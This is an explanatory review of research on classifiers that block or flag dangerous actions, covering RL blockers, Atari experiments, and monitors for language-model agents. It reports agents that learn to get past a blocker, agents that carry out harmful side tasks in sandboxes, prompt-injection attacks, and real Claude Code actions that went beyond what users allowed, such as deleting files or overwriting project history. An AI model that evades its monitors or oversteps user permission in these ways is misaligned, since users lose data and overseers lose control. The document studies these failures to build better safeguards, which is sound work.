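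Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, asked whether an agent can avoid a familiar danger in new surroundings. Their simplest world is a 5 × 5 grid with one lava square and one goal. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for stepping on the lava. Either event ends the episode, which otherwise stops after 50 steps. The agent trains on a fixed set of layouts, then gets one attempt at each new layout. Touching the lava counts as a catastrophe, and running out of time counts as an acceptable failure.

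The agent is a deep Q-network, like the one in Adventure Seeker. The team stored every state and action from its training, with a label for whether a catastrophe occurred, and trained a separate network, the blocker, to predict these labels. In a new layout, the blocker checks the action that the agent rates highest. If the predicted probability of a catastrophe exceeds a threshold, the blocker rejects the action and checks the next best one. If it rejects them all, the episode ends.

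Without a blocker, agents still stepped on the lava in some new layouts after training on 1,000 others. The blocker reduced these catastrophes, even when training had covered very few layouts. Averaging the reward estimates of nine separately trained agents also helped. But with more than 100 training layouts, the agent reached the goal less often with the blocker than without it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker raised too many false alarms. These false alarms matter more as the agent improves, because a better agent makes fewer mistakes for the blocker to stop.

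The second world was CoinRun, a game with computer-generated levels in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. The team removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on each of four training sets of 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. On new levels, five agents combined by voting or averaging their choices fell into the lava about as often as a single agent, and did slightly better only with the smallest training set. The team did not test a blocker in CoinRun, so this result is only indirect evidence about classifiers.

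Their explanation does apply to classifiers, though. In the grid, the fatal action comes exactly one step before the agent reaches the lava. In CoinRun, the agent jumps and lands in the lava several steps later, and nothing it does in mid-air can prevent that. A blocker that learned only from the last step before each catastrophe would flag the fall but allow the jump. The fear model for Cart-Pole had the same problem when its radius was too short.

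Kenton and colleagues also tried to predict catastrophes in CoinRun, so that the agent could ask a person for help. Each of the five agents has a network that estimates its future reward. The danger score combines these estimates:

U = α · μ + β · σ

Here μ is their average, σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they disagree, and α and β are weights. On 1,000 new levels, including σ improved predictions of a catastrophe in the next step for agents trained on 10 levels. It helped less when agents had trained on more levels or when the warning time was longer. Predicting a catastrophe within ten steps was also harder overall. The weaker predictions at ten steps limit the score's use for prevention, because one step before the lava the agent is usually already in the air.

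### A robot arm and a copy of its table

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) trained a danger model in simulation and used it on a real robot arm. The arm learned to pick a particular sweet from a cluttered table and to place one in a bowl, with 45 demonstrations for each task. It usually failed when the researchers moved the objects by up to 5 cm or turned them by up to 30 degrees.

To collect failures without damaging anything, they built a digital copy of the table from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. The copy uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as small coloured blobs and can draw it from any viewpoint. They ran the arm's policy in this copy about 500 times per task while moving objects, adding noise and pushing the arm towards the boundary between success and failure. About 40% of the runs failed.

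The danger model first computes a score h(s, a) for the present moment, based on whether the camera can see the object, whether the view resembles the demonstrations and whether the gripper is well placed. A small network learns how much weight to give each factor at each stage of the task. The weights need to vary because the gripper always hides the object during a grasp. When the researchers gave all three factors the same fixed weight, the score classified every successful run as unsafe.

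A second network then looks ahead:

Q(s, a) = min{ h(s, a), γ · Q(s′, π(s′)) }

Here s′ is the next state, π(s′) is the action the arm's own policy would take there, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Q resembles the safety value V of Seo and colleagues, but it is calculated as if the arm will keep following its usual policy, so it can be negative even when a better action would prevent the failure. When Q is negative, the system adjusts the arm's action in small steps in the direction that raises Q, until Q is no longer negative or it has taken ten steps.

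On the real arm, this raised the success rate from 25% to 100% for picking and from 20% to 100% for placing, with 50 runs per condition. (The 25% must be approximate, because 25% of 50 runs is 12.5.) Fifty successes in 50 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 7%. The runs tested the danger model and the corrections together, so they don't show how many real failures the model would catch on its own.

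The test was also not very demanding for transfer, because the copy showed the same table on which the arm would work, and the danger model never had to handle a new scene. After training, the system continued to update the positions of objects in the copy ten times a second from the arm's camera. The policy and the safety scores used images drawn from the copy, so their inputs on the real robot looked much like those in simulation. When Ahmed and Begum moved objects beyond the ranges used in training, the predictions became unreliable.

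The simulation reproduces the table's appearance but not the physics of gripping. It had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real arm. A catastrophe classifier trained on such runs will learn to label some bad grips as safe.

On simulated runs, Q reached an AUROC of 0.999, but this is weak evidence about real failures, and the score h for the present moment did equally well. Disagreement between five separately trained policies is a more useful comparison, and it reached only 0.525, barely better than chance. When the arm failed under familiar conditions, the five policies tended to choose the same wrong action. In CoinRun, disagreement helped most when the agents had seen very few levels. Both results suggest that disagreement reveals unfamiliar situations better than dangerous ones.

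### Real roads

In *Crash to Not Crash*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to recognize dangerous vehicles using crashes staged in a driving simulator, then tested it on real data. They first labelled the examples by what happened in the simulation, but these labels were very noisy, and classifiers trained on them performed poorly.

To solve this, the team extracted the vehicles' internal states from the simulator, predicted their future paths with a standard model of motion and used those paths to correct the labels. A simulator, unlike a dashcam, provides the exact position and motion of each vehicle. The method can also correct the labels of near-misses, which would be marked harmless if labels were based only on outcomes.

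When a collision was 1.6 to 1.8 seconds away, the classifier's miss rate was at least 18.5% lower than that of classifiers trained on real data. A follow-up, *Predicting vehicle collisions using data collected from video games*, also adapted the classifier's extracted features, and reports a reduction of at least 23.2% compared with training on scarce real data alone. According to KAIST, the team's university in Korea, the classifier picks up cues such as wheel angles, orientations and speeds. These cues are plausibly related to danger, so the classifier is less likely to be relying on quirks of the game's graphics.

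This is direct evidence that simulated crashes can teach a classifier to recognize real danger, and can do so better than a small set of real crashes. It doesn't show that they would do better than a large set. The two percentages measure only misses, so they don't show whether the classifier raised more false alarms.

Simulated data did much worse on its own in a recent test of planners, the networks that choose a car's path. In *WorkIng*, Xie, Rößle and colleagues (2026) measured transfer from simulated to real roads, though they did not test catastrophe classifiers. They recorded 32 km of driving through motorway road works and built 24 road-works scenarios in the CARLA simulator. They then trained two planners, UniAD and VAD, on the real data, the simulated data or both. The table shows how often the planned path crossed an obstacle in the real test recordings, averaged over three planning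 horizons of up to two seconds.

| Training data | UniAD, day | UniAD, night | VAD, day | VAD, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2.14% | 2.19% | 1.87% | 2.16% |
| Simulated | 6.98% | 5.51% | 6.78% | 5.82% |
| Both | 1.17% | 1.65% | 1.09% | 1.78% |

With simulated data alone, the planned collision rate was 2.5 to 3.6 times as high as with real data. Adding simulated data to the real data reduced the rate by 18% to 45%. These collisions are hypothetical, because the recorded traffic does not react to the planner's choices.

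The real training data had an advantage here because it came from the same stretch of road as the test data. Xie and colleagues' results for object detectors show that real data can lose its advantage over simulated data when it comes from a different setting. One detector that used both cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) scored 76.6 out of 100 in daytime after training on the real road works, 19.1 after training on the simulated ones and 15.7 after training on real recordings of ordinary driving.

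The loss also depended on the sensor. A lidar-only detector trained on simulated data kept just under a quarter of its daytime score, while a camera-only detector kept a tenth. A catastrophe classifier that relies on camera images may therefore have a greater need for real examples than one that works with distances and speeds. But a planner has to produce a precise path, while a classifier only has to produce a danger score, so the size of these losses is a poor guide to how much a classifier would lose.

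### Finding where a simulation misleads

A simulator can also leave out something important. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driving simulator with no emergency vehicles. An agent trained there can't distinguish an ambulance from any other big white vehicle, so it doesn't pull over. Further training in the simulator would not help. A catastrophe classifier trained there would have the same gap, and might make the mistake with high confidence because it has seen other big white vehicles in training.

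Ramakrishnan and colleagues call an observation a blind spot if it could come from a real situation in which the agent's chosen action is unacceptable. They train a model to predict blind spots from limited feedback from an overseer who can see the true situation. The overseer either corrects the agent while it acts or demonstrates the task.

An observation can be a blind spot however many "acceptable" labels it has, because a single "unacceptable" label is enough to prove that it is one. Suppose one in 50 big white vehicles is an ambulance. After 20 encounters, there is a 67% chance that none was an ambulance and all 20 labels are "acceptable". It takes about 150 encounters to have a 95% chance of meeting at least one. Demonstrations add another kind of noise, since the overseer may act differently from the agent even when both actions are fine.

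The method estimates how noisy the labels are and combines the labels for each observation. It then trains a classifier on the combined labels to predict labels for unlabeled observations. Like the fear model, the classifier trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples, so without correction it would flag too many observations. The team therefore adjusts the threshold on separate data until the share of flagged observations matches the estimated share of blind spots.

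The experiments used modified computer games as the "real world". In one game, the agent catches falling fruit, and the modified version adds bad fruit that the agent can't distinguish from good. With an overseer who objected only to serious mistakes, the model's F1 on unlabelled observations was at least 70 when the feedback covered randomly chosen situations, 52 with corrections, and no higher than 27 with demonstrations. A good player stays away from bad fruit, so demonstrations contain few examples of the danger. With corrections, the agent gets closer to the danger, but the corrections still tend to steer it away before it reaches the worst positions.

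Even so, an agent that used the model to decide when to ask for help earned more reward than one that never asked, and it asked fairly rarely. Developers could use the same approach to find situations that their simulator misrepresents, then add those situations to the simulator. The main assumption is that blind spots coincide with something the agent can observe, such as a vehicle's size or colour. If they don't, the model has no basis for predicting new ones.

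### An agent that learns around its blocker

Unlike the tests so far, Saunders and colleagues' experiment used an agent that learned from the classifier's decisions. For 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a new agent play a slowed-down Atari game, blocked every catastrophic action and penalized the agent for trying it. The team then trained a blocker on these decisions, set its threshold low to avoid misses, and had it take over for another 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

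The team defined a catastrophe for each game. In Pong, the agent must not move its paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it must not shoot its own defensive barriers. In Road Runner, it must not lose a life on the first level. The team chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so the difficulty that arose in CoinRun did not affect the blocker.

In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each game. The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe attempted by several other agents, including one previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. This is impressive transfer between agents, although the danger depended only on the paddle's position.

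The blocker had to stay in place because an agent that had mastered Pong still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 episodes. As the agent continued to learn, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped only when the team froze the agent's network and removed the randomness from its choices. Agents that were penalized but not blocked never stopped causing catastrophes.

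Road Runner was harder because the agent can gain points by dying at the right moment. It then repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than it would on the second. An early blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, and deaths were rare for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker did not classify this as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight.

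The team spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the blocker's 20,000 training frames and retrained it. Deaths fell from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 per 10,000 without oversight.

### Why training changes the failures

An agent that trains under a blocker changes the mix of failures that the blocker faces. Suppose the agent at first tries to die 1,000 times in a million frames, and the blocker catches 990 attempts and misses 10, a false-negative rate of 1%. Caught attempts bring a penalty and missed ones bring extra points, so the agent learns to make fewer of the kind that gets caught and more of the kind that gets missed. If caught attempts fall to 10 and missed ones rise to 500, the blocker misses 500 of 510, or 98%. The blocker hasn't changed, so a test on the original failures would still give 1%.

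The same can happen when developers use a classifier's score as a penalty, because the agent can lower the penalty by finding dangerous states that the classifier scores too low.

This effect is strongest when failure brings reward, as in Road Runner. In Pong, entering the forbidden zone normally brought no reward, so the agent had little reason to look for gaps in the blocker. But an agent's failures can change even without that incentive, because a more skilled agent reaches new places. Saunders and colleagues give the example of Montezuma's Revenge, a game with ledges in many rooms. An agent might need 100 million frames to reach all of those rooms, and a person would need at least a year to watch that many frames.

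### What repeated rounds can repair

Saunders and colleagues suggest further periods of human oversight as the agent's behaviour shifts, adding the new failures to the blocker's training data. Each round can fix the weaknesses that the agent has found since the last one. These failures are more useful examples than random ones because they get past the current blocker.

But someone has to notice these failures before adding them to the training data. This was easy in Road Runner because the game counts deaths, but an agent that deletes the wrong files may leave no such signal. The failures also have to happen first, unless a person is watching and steps in. That is acceptable in a simulator but defeats the purpose of a blocker on a real system.

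It is also unclear how many rounds are enough. The agent should eventually run out of gaps to exploit if there are few ways to fail, or if the blocker generalizes well from each. There is little evidence from Road Runner that this happens. In preliminary experiments, the agent found different weaknesses in an even earlier blocker. The final improvement came from correcting old labels, so the experiment did not test the effect of adding new failures. Retraining also made Redwood Research's injury classifier harder to fool, but not reliable.

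The rounds also get longer as failures become rarer. Saunders and colleagues suggest using agents that seek out catastrophes early, perhaps after practising in a simulator. They also suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches danger or an unfamiliar situation. The rule for when to call must then catch every new kind of catastrophe. Where speed doesn't matter, the system could block any unfamiliar action until a person has judged it.

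Running all the rounds in a simulator would make the failures harmless, but Saunders and colleagues doubted this would be enough. They considered it infeasible to simulate people accurately for many tasks, and thought tasks involving people were the most safety-critical. It is particularly hard to predict how people will change their strategy in response to an AI system. For example, if drivers learn that a self-driving car always gives way, some may start cutting in front of it. A classifier trained with simulated drivers who never adapt would have no examples of the resulting near-misses.

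## Do classifiers trained on written transcripts catch the failures of working agents?

Classifiers for language-model agents are often trained on written transcripts rather than records of real agent runs. Researchers have tested them on other written transcripts, runs in which agents used software, real conversations and, at Anthropic, dangerous actions that agents took during ordinary work. The tests closer to real failures also differ in other ways, such as the kind of harm or the transcript format, so a lower score does not always mean that a classifier learned the wrong thing.

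### Written test transcripts

*AgentDoG* tests classifiers with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained on transcripts from the paper's own pipeline. The test set was 500 separate transcripts from the same pipeline, built around tools that did not appear in the training data. The smallest classifier judged 92.8% of them correctly. It caught 95.6% of the dangerous transcripts and flagged 10% of the harmless ones.

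*ATBench* (Li, Luo et al., 2026) describes a second version of this test set, with 1,000 transcripts. On average, they are about 2.6 times as long as those in the first version, and in some, a risk enters early but takes effect only several turns later. Five people reviewed the whole set and corrected five of the safe or unsafe labels. On this version, the same classifier's accuracy fell to 64.0%. It still caught 88.9% of the unsafe transcripts, but it also flagged about 61% of the safe ones.

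Part of the drop reflects a harder test. GPT-5.2, which had no special training on such transcripts, fell from 90.0% to 69.0%, though its first score may be inflated because it was one of the four models whose votes helped set the first version's labels. The second version is not harder for every model, since Gemini 3 Flash scored about the same on both (75.6% and 76.4%). AgentDoG may have relied on features of the first version, such as the short gap between a risk and its consequence. This weakness appeared when the danger was constructed in a new way, though it had not appeared with new tools.

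StepGuard, the classifier that Zheng and colleagues trained on StepGen's transcripts, scored 71.2% on the second version, compared with 61.9% for AgentDoG. StepGuard had an advantage because StepGen samples its tools and risks the way ATBench does. The scores also depend on the set-up. GPT-5.4 scored 65.9% in this comparison but 73.7% when Li and colleagues tested it, a difference almost as large as StepGuard's lead over AgentDoG.

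A classifier can correctly flag a transcript as dangerous without identifying what went wrong. When Li and colleagues tested AgentDoG's diagnoses of the dangerous transcripts, it identified the right source of risk in 46.8% of them and the right failure mode in 16.5%. Some failure modes are hard to tell apart, and human annotators agreed on the failure mode only 67.3% of the time. Still, a classifier that flags most harmless transcripts will also flag many dangerous ones without detecting what makes them dangerous.

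One language model, Qwen3-235B, generated the transcripts in ATBench, so a classifier can do well by recognizing patterns in that model's output. A high score on ATBench is therefore weak evidence that a classifier would catch an agent's real mistakes, though a low score is still a reason to distrust it. Li and colleagues warn against treating the transcripts as equivalent to those of deployed agents.

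To show that their synthetic data is useful beyond their own benchmark, they also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small general model, on 2,000 generated transcripts and tested it on R-Judge, an older set of 564 records that they describe as real agent interactions. Its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6%, or about 37 more records judged correctly. The gain is too large to put down to chance, and it came on data from another team. But researchers may have chosen the tasks or planted the attacks, so records of real agents may not show real failures. The records are also short, with about five turns each, and some general models do very well on them without special training. Gemini 3 Flash scored 95.2% in tests reported in *AgentDoG*.

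### From written transcripts to executed runs

In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on executed runs and compared them with AgentDoG, which was trained on written transcripts. To get the runs, they first had an agent search the research literature for ways computer-using agents go wrong. From 110 papers, it drew up 28 risk categories and 32 attack methods. Their pipeline turned these into 7,308 harmful tasks, each split into two to five steps that look harmless on their own.

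The agent OpenClaw attempted the tasks, and an annotation program labelled each run as safe or unsafe. The team kept runs in which the agent refused or stopped, because they contain the same threat without the harm. It then trained three existing guard models on the labelled runs.

The test tasks came from AgentHazard, a benchmark by several of the same researchers. OpenClaw attempted each task with four language models, for 263 runs per model. Feng and colleagues kept the benchmark's tasks and labels out of the training data. But the same agent produced the training and test runs, in the same format, so the test measures whether a classifier can recognize new harmful tasks in a familiar setting.

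In the headline result, average accuracy rose from 38.79% for off-the-shelf guard models to 82.38% for the three trained on BraveGuard's data. Both averages cover only the 263 runs with GPT-5.5, of which 195 were dangerous, so a classifier that flagged every run would score 74%. The table shows the individual results for these runs. The last column follows from the other two and the number of dangerous runs.

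| Classifier | Accuracy | Dangerous runs caught | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 74.1% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 with instructions | 74.1% | 85.1% | 57% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 27.0% | 3.6% | 6% |
| AgentDoG, 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 60.5% | 22% |
| AgentDoG, 8 billion parameters | 64.3% | 59.0% | 21% |
| BraveGuard, based on Qwen3-Guard-8B | 83.7% | 91.3% | 38% |
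| BraveGuard, based on Llama-Guard-8B | 82.5% | 92.8% | 47% |

LlamaGuard3-8B is typical of the five guards in the off-the-shelf average that were not made for agent transcripts. These five caught 1% to 13% of the dangerous runs and pulled the average down. AgentDoG is the fairer comparison, and the gain in accuracy over it is about 18 points instead of 44.

BraveGuard's classifiers also flag many more harmless runs than AgentDoG does, so part of their higher catch rate comes from flagging more runs overall. Without an AUROC for each classifier, we can't tell how large that part is. About 93% of the runs with Gemini 3.1 Pro were dangerous, and flagging every one of those runs would have been more accurate than using any of the three BraveGuard classifiers.

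AgentDoG's two rows are the most direct evidence here on how well training with written transcripts carries over to working agents. On the first version of ATBench, its two classifiers flagged 21% and 23% of harmless transcripts, almost exactly their rates on the executed runs. They caught 96% and 98% of the written failures but only about 60% of the executed ones. When other language models drove OpenClaw, they caught between 55% and 82% of the failures.

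The unfamiliar format probably explains some of this loss, and the attacks differ too. The opposite test suggests that a change of format need not lower scores so much. The BraveGuard classifier based on Qwen3-Guard-8B, which had trained only on OpenClaw's executed runs, scored 86.4% on the written transcripts in the first version of ATBench. The two AgentDoG classifiers, which had trained on transcripts in that format, scored only slightly higher, at 87.4% and 87.6%. This is one comparison by BraveGuard's developers, but it is a reason to include executed runs in the training data where developers have the resources to produce them.

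The choice of training tasks also affected accuracy. A classifier built on Qwen3-Guard-8B and trained on tasks from a fixed, hand-written list of risks was 58% accurate on the GPT-5.5 runs. Adding risks found in the literature raised accuracy to 75%, and also generating new tasks aimed at the classifier's errors on its validation data raised it to 84%. The first classifier was trained on executed runs too, but it still did worse than flagging everything, so executing the tasks does not make up for covering too few kinds of failure.

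### Guarding an agent while it works

The tests so far measure how well a classifier judges a finished transcript, but a classifier used to block actions has to judge the next action before its consequences are visible. Training for the first task does not guarantee success at the second. Zheng and colleagues tested the smallest AgentDoG classifier on two sets of individual actions, where it scored 53.7% and 51.2%. A general model of the same family and size, without the training on transcripts, scored 86.6% and 72.1%. AgentDoG was trained on labels for whole transcripts, which don't identify the action that made a run dangerous. StepGuard, which was trained on labels for individual actions, scored 95.7% and 73.8%.

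Zheng and colleagues also had StepGuard check the actions of a working agent driven by the language model Qwen3.6-35B. They used two environments where attackers try to divert the agent from its task. The attacks succeeded in 1.2% of cases in AgentDojo and 9.3% in AgentDyn. These rates were on average 77.3% lower than without a guard, which implies a fall from about 23% to 5%. The agent's score on harmless tasks dropped by only 2.8 points on average.

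The result on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent behaviour, was less favourable. StepGuard reduced the score for malicious actions from 22.8 to 3.4, but the completion rate for harmless tasks also fell by about a quarter, from 70.9% to 52.8%. None of the other guards in the comparison struck a clearly good balance between reducing malicious actions and preserving harmless tasks either.

These tests show that a classifier trained on written transcripts can prevent harm in executed runs. They don't give its false-negative rate, since they test the whole system, where an attack can also fail because the agent resists it or makes a mistake. The attackers did not adapt to the guard, and the agent did not train against it, so the tests leave out the problem that Saunders and colleagues met in Road Runner.

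### Sandbox runs with a harmful side task

Storf and colleagues tested classifiers on 7,500 runs in five sandboxes, closed environments where agents run real code and use tools without affecting anyone outside. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each produced a third of the runs. Each agent had an ordinary task, such as extracting error logs or scheduling a meeting. In half the runs, the agent was also told to complete a harmful side task. A fixed procedure checked at the end whether it had done so, which makes the labels more objective than a language model's opinion of a transcript.

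Storf and colleagues also used the check to filter the test set, discarding about 49% of the runs with a side task because the agent had not completed it. Some of those agents may have tried and failed. A catastrophe classifier should flag such attempts too, but the test does not show whether these classifiers would.

For the main results, the team prompted language models instead of training a network. It wrote or generated 15 sets of instructions, gave each to three models, and picked the combination of instructions and model that best separated scheming from harmless behaviour in 1,000 synthetic transcripts. It did this once with transcripts from STRIDE and once with transcripts from Gloom, then tested both selected combinations on the sandbox runs.

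The measure is a partial AUROC, which considers only false-positive rates up to 20%. Storf and colleagues take the area under the curve in that range and divide it by 0.2:

partial AUROC = (1 / 0.2) × area under the curve from 0 to 0.2

The score is the average share of dangerous runs caught as the false-positive rate goes from 0 to 20%. A perfect classifier scores 1. Random guessing flags dangerous and harmless runs at the same rate, so it scores 0.1.

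The classifier chosen on STRIDE scored 0.866, and the one chosen on Gloom 0.853. At these false-positive rates, they caught about 85% of the dangerous runs on average, even though language models wrote the synthetic transcripts and the test runs came from agents using real tools. This is strong evidence that written transcripts can help developers choose a good classifier for executed runs.

It is less clear that written transcripts are better than sandbox data for training classifiers to catch these failures. When the team chose and refined instructions on 1,000 separate sandbox runs, the classifier scored 0.81, with a 95% interval of 0.79 to 0.83. One would expect data from the test environments to give the better classifier, but these runs covered only some of the five environments, and the team limited the search to one round of refinement.

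Further tuning on the synthetic transcripts generally brought no improvement. The one exception was that the test score rose significantly when people refined the instructions using STRIDE's transcripts.

In a smaller experiment, Storf and colleagues trained Kimi K2.6, an openly available language model, on all 2,000 synthetic transcripts and tested it on about 6,700 sandbox runs. Choosing the best of the 15 sets of instructions had already raised the model's partial AUROC by 0.19 over a minimal prompt. Training did not significantly improve on that result.

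Training produced large gains in BraveGuard and StepGuard, but those classifiers started as small models that did badly on agent transcripts, while Kimi K2.6 was much more capable to begin with. Synthetic data may be most useful for teaching a small, cheap classifier what a large model can already do with good instructions. Storf and colleagues tried only one model and one training configuration, so more extensive training could still help.

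The scores also don't show how well a classifier works at very low false-positive rates. Rates below 1% make up only a twentieth of the range that the partial AUROC covers, so a classifier could catch no failures at those rates and still score 0.866. A company that monitors millions of runs might need a false-positive rate that low.

Storf and colleagues conclude that developers do not necessarily need to observe failures in deployment to guard against them. The experiment supports this for agents that follow harmful instructions. It provides little evidence about agents that cause harm by accident or form harmful goals of their own, because every dangerous run began with an assigned side task.

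### Real conversations

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained classifiers on synthetic text and tested them on text written by people. The classifiers detect high-stakes conversations, in which a language model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The label depends on the situation, not on how the model responds, so the study did not test whether the classifiers catch failures.

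The classifiers are probes, which reuse the monitored model's own calculations. As Llama-3.3-70B processes a conversation, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. For most experiments, the team used a probe that computes two scores from each token's activations. One estimates how strongly the token suggests high stakes, and the other sets the token's weight. The probe takes the weighted average of the first scores and converts it into a probability. Because the activations already exist, this takes about a million times less computation than running a separate language model as the classifier.

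GPT-4o wrote the training data. Its first attempts relied too heavily on particular words to signal the stakes, so the team had it invent situations first and then write several messages for each, in different styles and languages. The team also removed examples that a word-counting classifier could sort too easily.

The test used six existing datasets, including medical records, mental health texts and attempts to provoke harmful answers. Five contain natural text and the sixth contains synthetic conversations with tool use, so the natural text included few, if any, records of agents at work. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of prompted or fine-tuned language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters.

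At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught 55%. The AUROC is still high because it averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, then in a million conversations the probe would catch 430 high-stakes ones, miss 570 and raise about 10,000 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter and having a larger model examine the uncertain cases.

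McKenzie and colleagues also tested the probe on difficult examples they wrote by hand. It still relied on particular words, so the filtering had not removed all the shortcuts from the synthetic data. The probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". Low-stakes wording, such as "minor wound", sometimes lowered the score of a serious case.

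The scores on natural text may also be somewhat inflated. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score higher by learning how GPT-4o in particular labels high stakes. This is less of a concern because people who checked samples largely agreed with the labels. But the team also dropped the cases that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous, which a deployed classifier would have to handle.

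### Real failures

Anthropic tested its Claude Code classifier on real and synthetic dangerous actions. The classifier is a language model, Sonnet 4.6, that applies written criteria in two stages. The first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block uncertain cases. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions and releases those it classifies as safe. Anthropic also measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work.

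| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

(6.6% of 52 actions is not a whole number, so the figure may be an average over several runs of the classifier.) The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The miss rate on real actions is at least three times the rate on synthetic ones both before and after the second stage, so careful reasoning does not close the gap.

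Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only 52 real cases. If the classifier's true miss rate on real failures were 5.7%, it would miss nine or more in only about one in 400 samples of that size. The synthetic leaks were also not all obvious, since many involved disguised data.

Even so, the gap does not measure transfer, because the classifier was trained on neither set and the two sets contain different failures. In the synthetic set, the agent sends data where it should not go. In the real set, it tries to help but does more than the user allowed, for instance by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. A classifier could miss more of the second kind even if both sets were real or both were synthetic.

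Anthropic's account of the errors supports this explanation. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, if a user asks the agent to clean up a proposed change to a program and the agent overwrites the project's history, the classifier may detect that this is destructive but treat the request as permission. No change to the instructions has solved the problem without unacceptable drawbacks.

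Consent matters much less for the leaks. Anthropic notes that sending a project's secret settings to an outside address goes against the user's intent, whatever prompted the agent to do it. The classifier missed 7% of the attacks Apollo Research inserted, which is much closer to its miss rate for synthetic leaks than to its rate for overeager actions. This supports Anthropic's point, although the classifier may have changed between the tests.

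This suggests that developers who train on written transcripts would miss the hardest part of the task if they only gathered a large collection of plainly forbidden acts. The classifier also needs pairs of examples in which the same action is allowed in one but not the other because the user's request differs. Qu and colleagues' scenarios with and without a statement of what the user had authorized come close to this, but the statement is more explicit than most real requests.

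The classifier's input also affects the result. Anthropic gives its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's messages and the tools' replies made it worse on the real overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's explanations were persuasive or the transcript became harder to read. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The AgentDoG and BraveGuard classifiers read the whole transcript, so their scores might not hold in a system like Anthropic's.

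The 17% figure may be too low. Anthropic adjusted the first stage using the same 52 actions, so they are not an independent test of it. The actions also include only failures that somebody noticed, and failures that people missed may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

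## How should a few real failures be combined with many synthetic ones?

Suppose a developer has 50 real failures and 20,000 synthetic ones. Most of the training data has to be synthetic, but only real failures can show how often an agent does something dangerous in actual use, or how many of those actions the classifier misses. A real failure is no longer a fair test once developers have trained the classifier on it.

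### Training on a related task

In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) measured how far synthetic data can replace examples of a classifier's target task. They trained Qwen3 language models to classify text by answering 1 or 0. The synthetic set had about 50,000 short conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack or similar harm. A language model, instructed to avoid borderline cases, wrote the conversations by combining invented users and scenarios. The target task was to recognize transcripts in which an agent carried out a harmful side task. These transcripts came from Storf and colleagues' sandbox runs.

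Training on the conversations alone gave 75% of the improvement from training on the target task. If training on the target task raised the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.92, for instance, training on the conversations would raise it to 0.89. Synthetic conversations about chemical weapons, which are less like the target task, helped less.

Martin and Roger then kept the target transcripts in the training set and added more and more of the conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model was still improving when the conversations outnumbered the transcripts 14 to 1, even though that ratio might have been expected to turn it into a pure cyberattack classifier. Each kind of example came with its own instructions, which may have helped the model keep the two tasks apart.

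However, the roughly 3,000 transcripts that represented scarce data were not real failures. With Anthropic's 52 real cases, a ratio of 14 to 1 would allow only 728 synthetic examples. Combining those 52 cases with AuraGen's 20,000 plans would give a ratio of about 385 to 1, far outside the range tested.

### Two ways of learning too much

The trained classifiers sometimes inferred a rule from the training data and applied it in place of their instructions. Martin and Roger describe two forms of this:

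- **Overflowing.** The classifier applies a broader rule than the one it was given. After training on cyberattacks, a model that was asked only about cyberattacks also flagged chemical weapons and misinformation.
- **Sticking.** The classifier keeps applying the old rule after the instructions change. Asked whether the user was French, the model went on answering yes to the kinds of cyberattack it had seen in training. Before training, it had answered correctly.

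It might be useful for a catastrophe classifier to generalize beyond its synthetic examples, since it can then catch dangers that nobody listed. But if it applies a learned rule everywhere, that is a problem for any developer whose rules vary. For example, if one company allows its agent to delete test databases and another doesn't, a classifier trained on synthetic data may enforce the same rule on both.

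Further training on ordinary instructions largely removed both problems and reduced accuracy only slightly, but the order of training mattered. The team had 3,000 labelled transcripts, each contributing one token to the training loss, and 200,000 instruction examples containing about 800 million tokens. When they shuffled the two together, the labels had almost no influence. Training on the labels first, then the instructions, preserved the benefit, and multiplying the loss on each label by 125 also helped.

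Synthetic failures dilute real ones in a similar way. If every example counts equally, 52 real cases among 20,000 synthetic ones make up 0.26% of the loss. Giving each real case a weight of 100 raises that share to about a fifth, but the classifier may then memorize them.

### How many harmful and hard examples?

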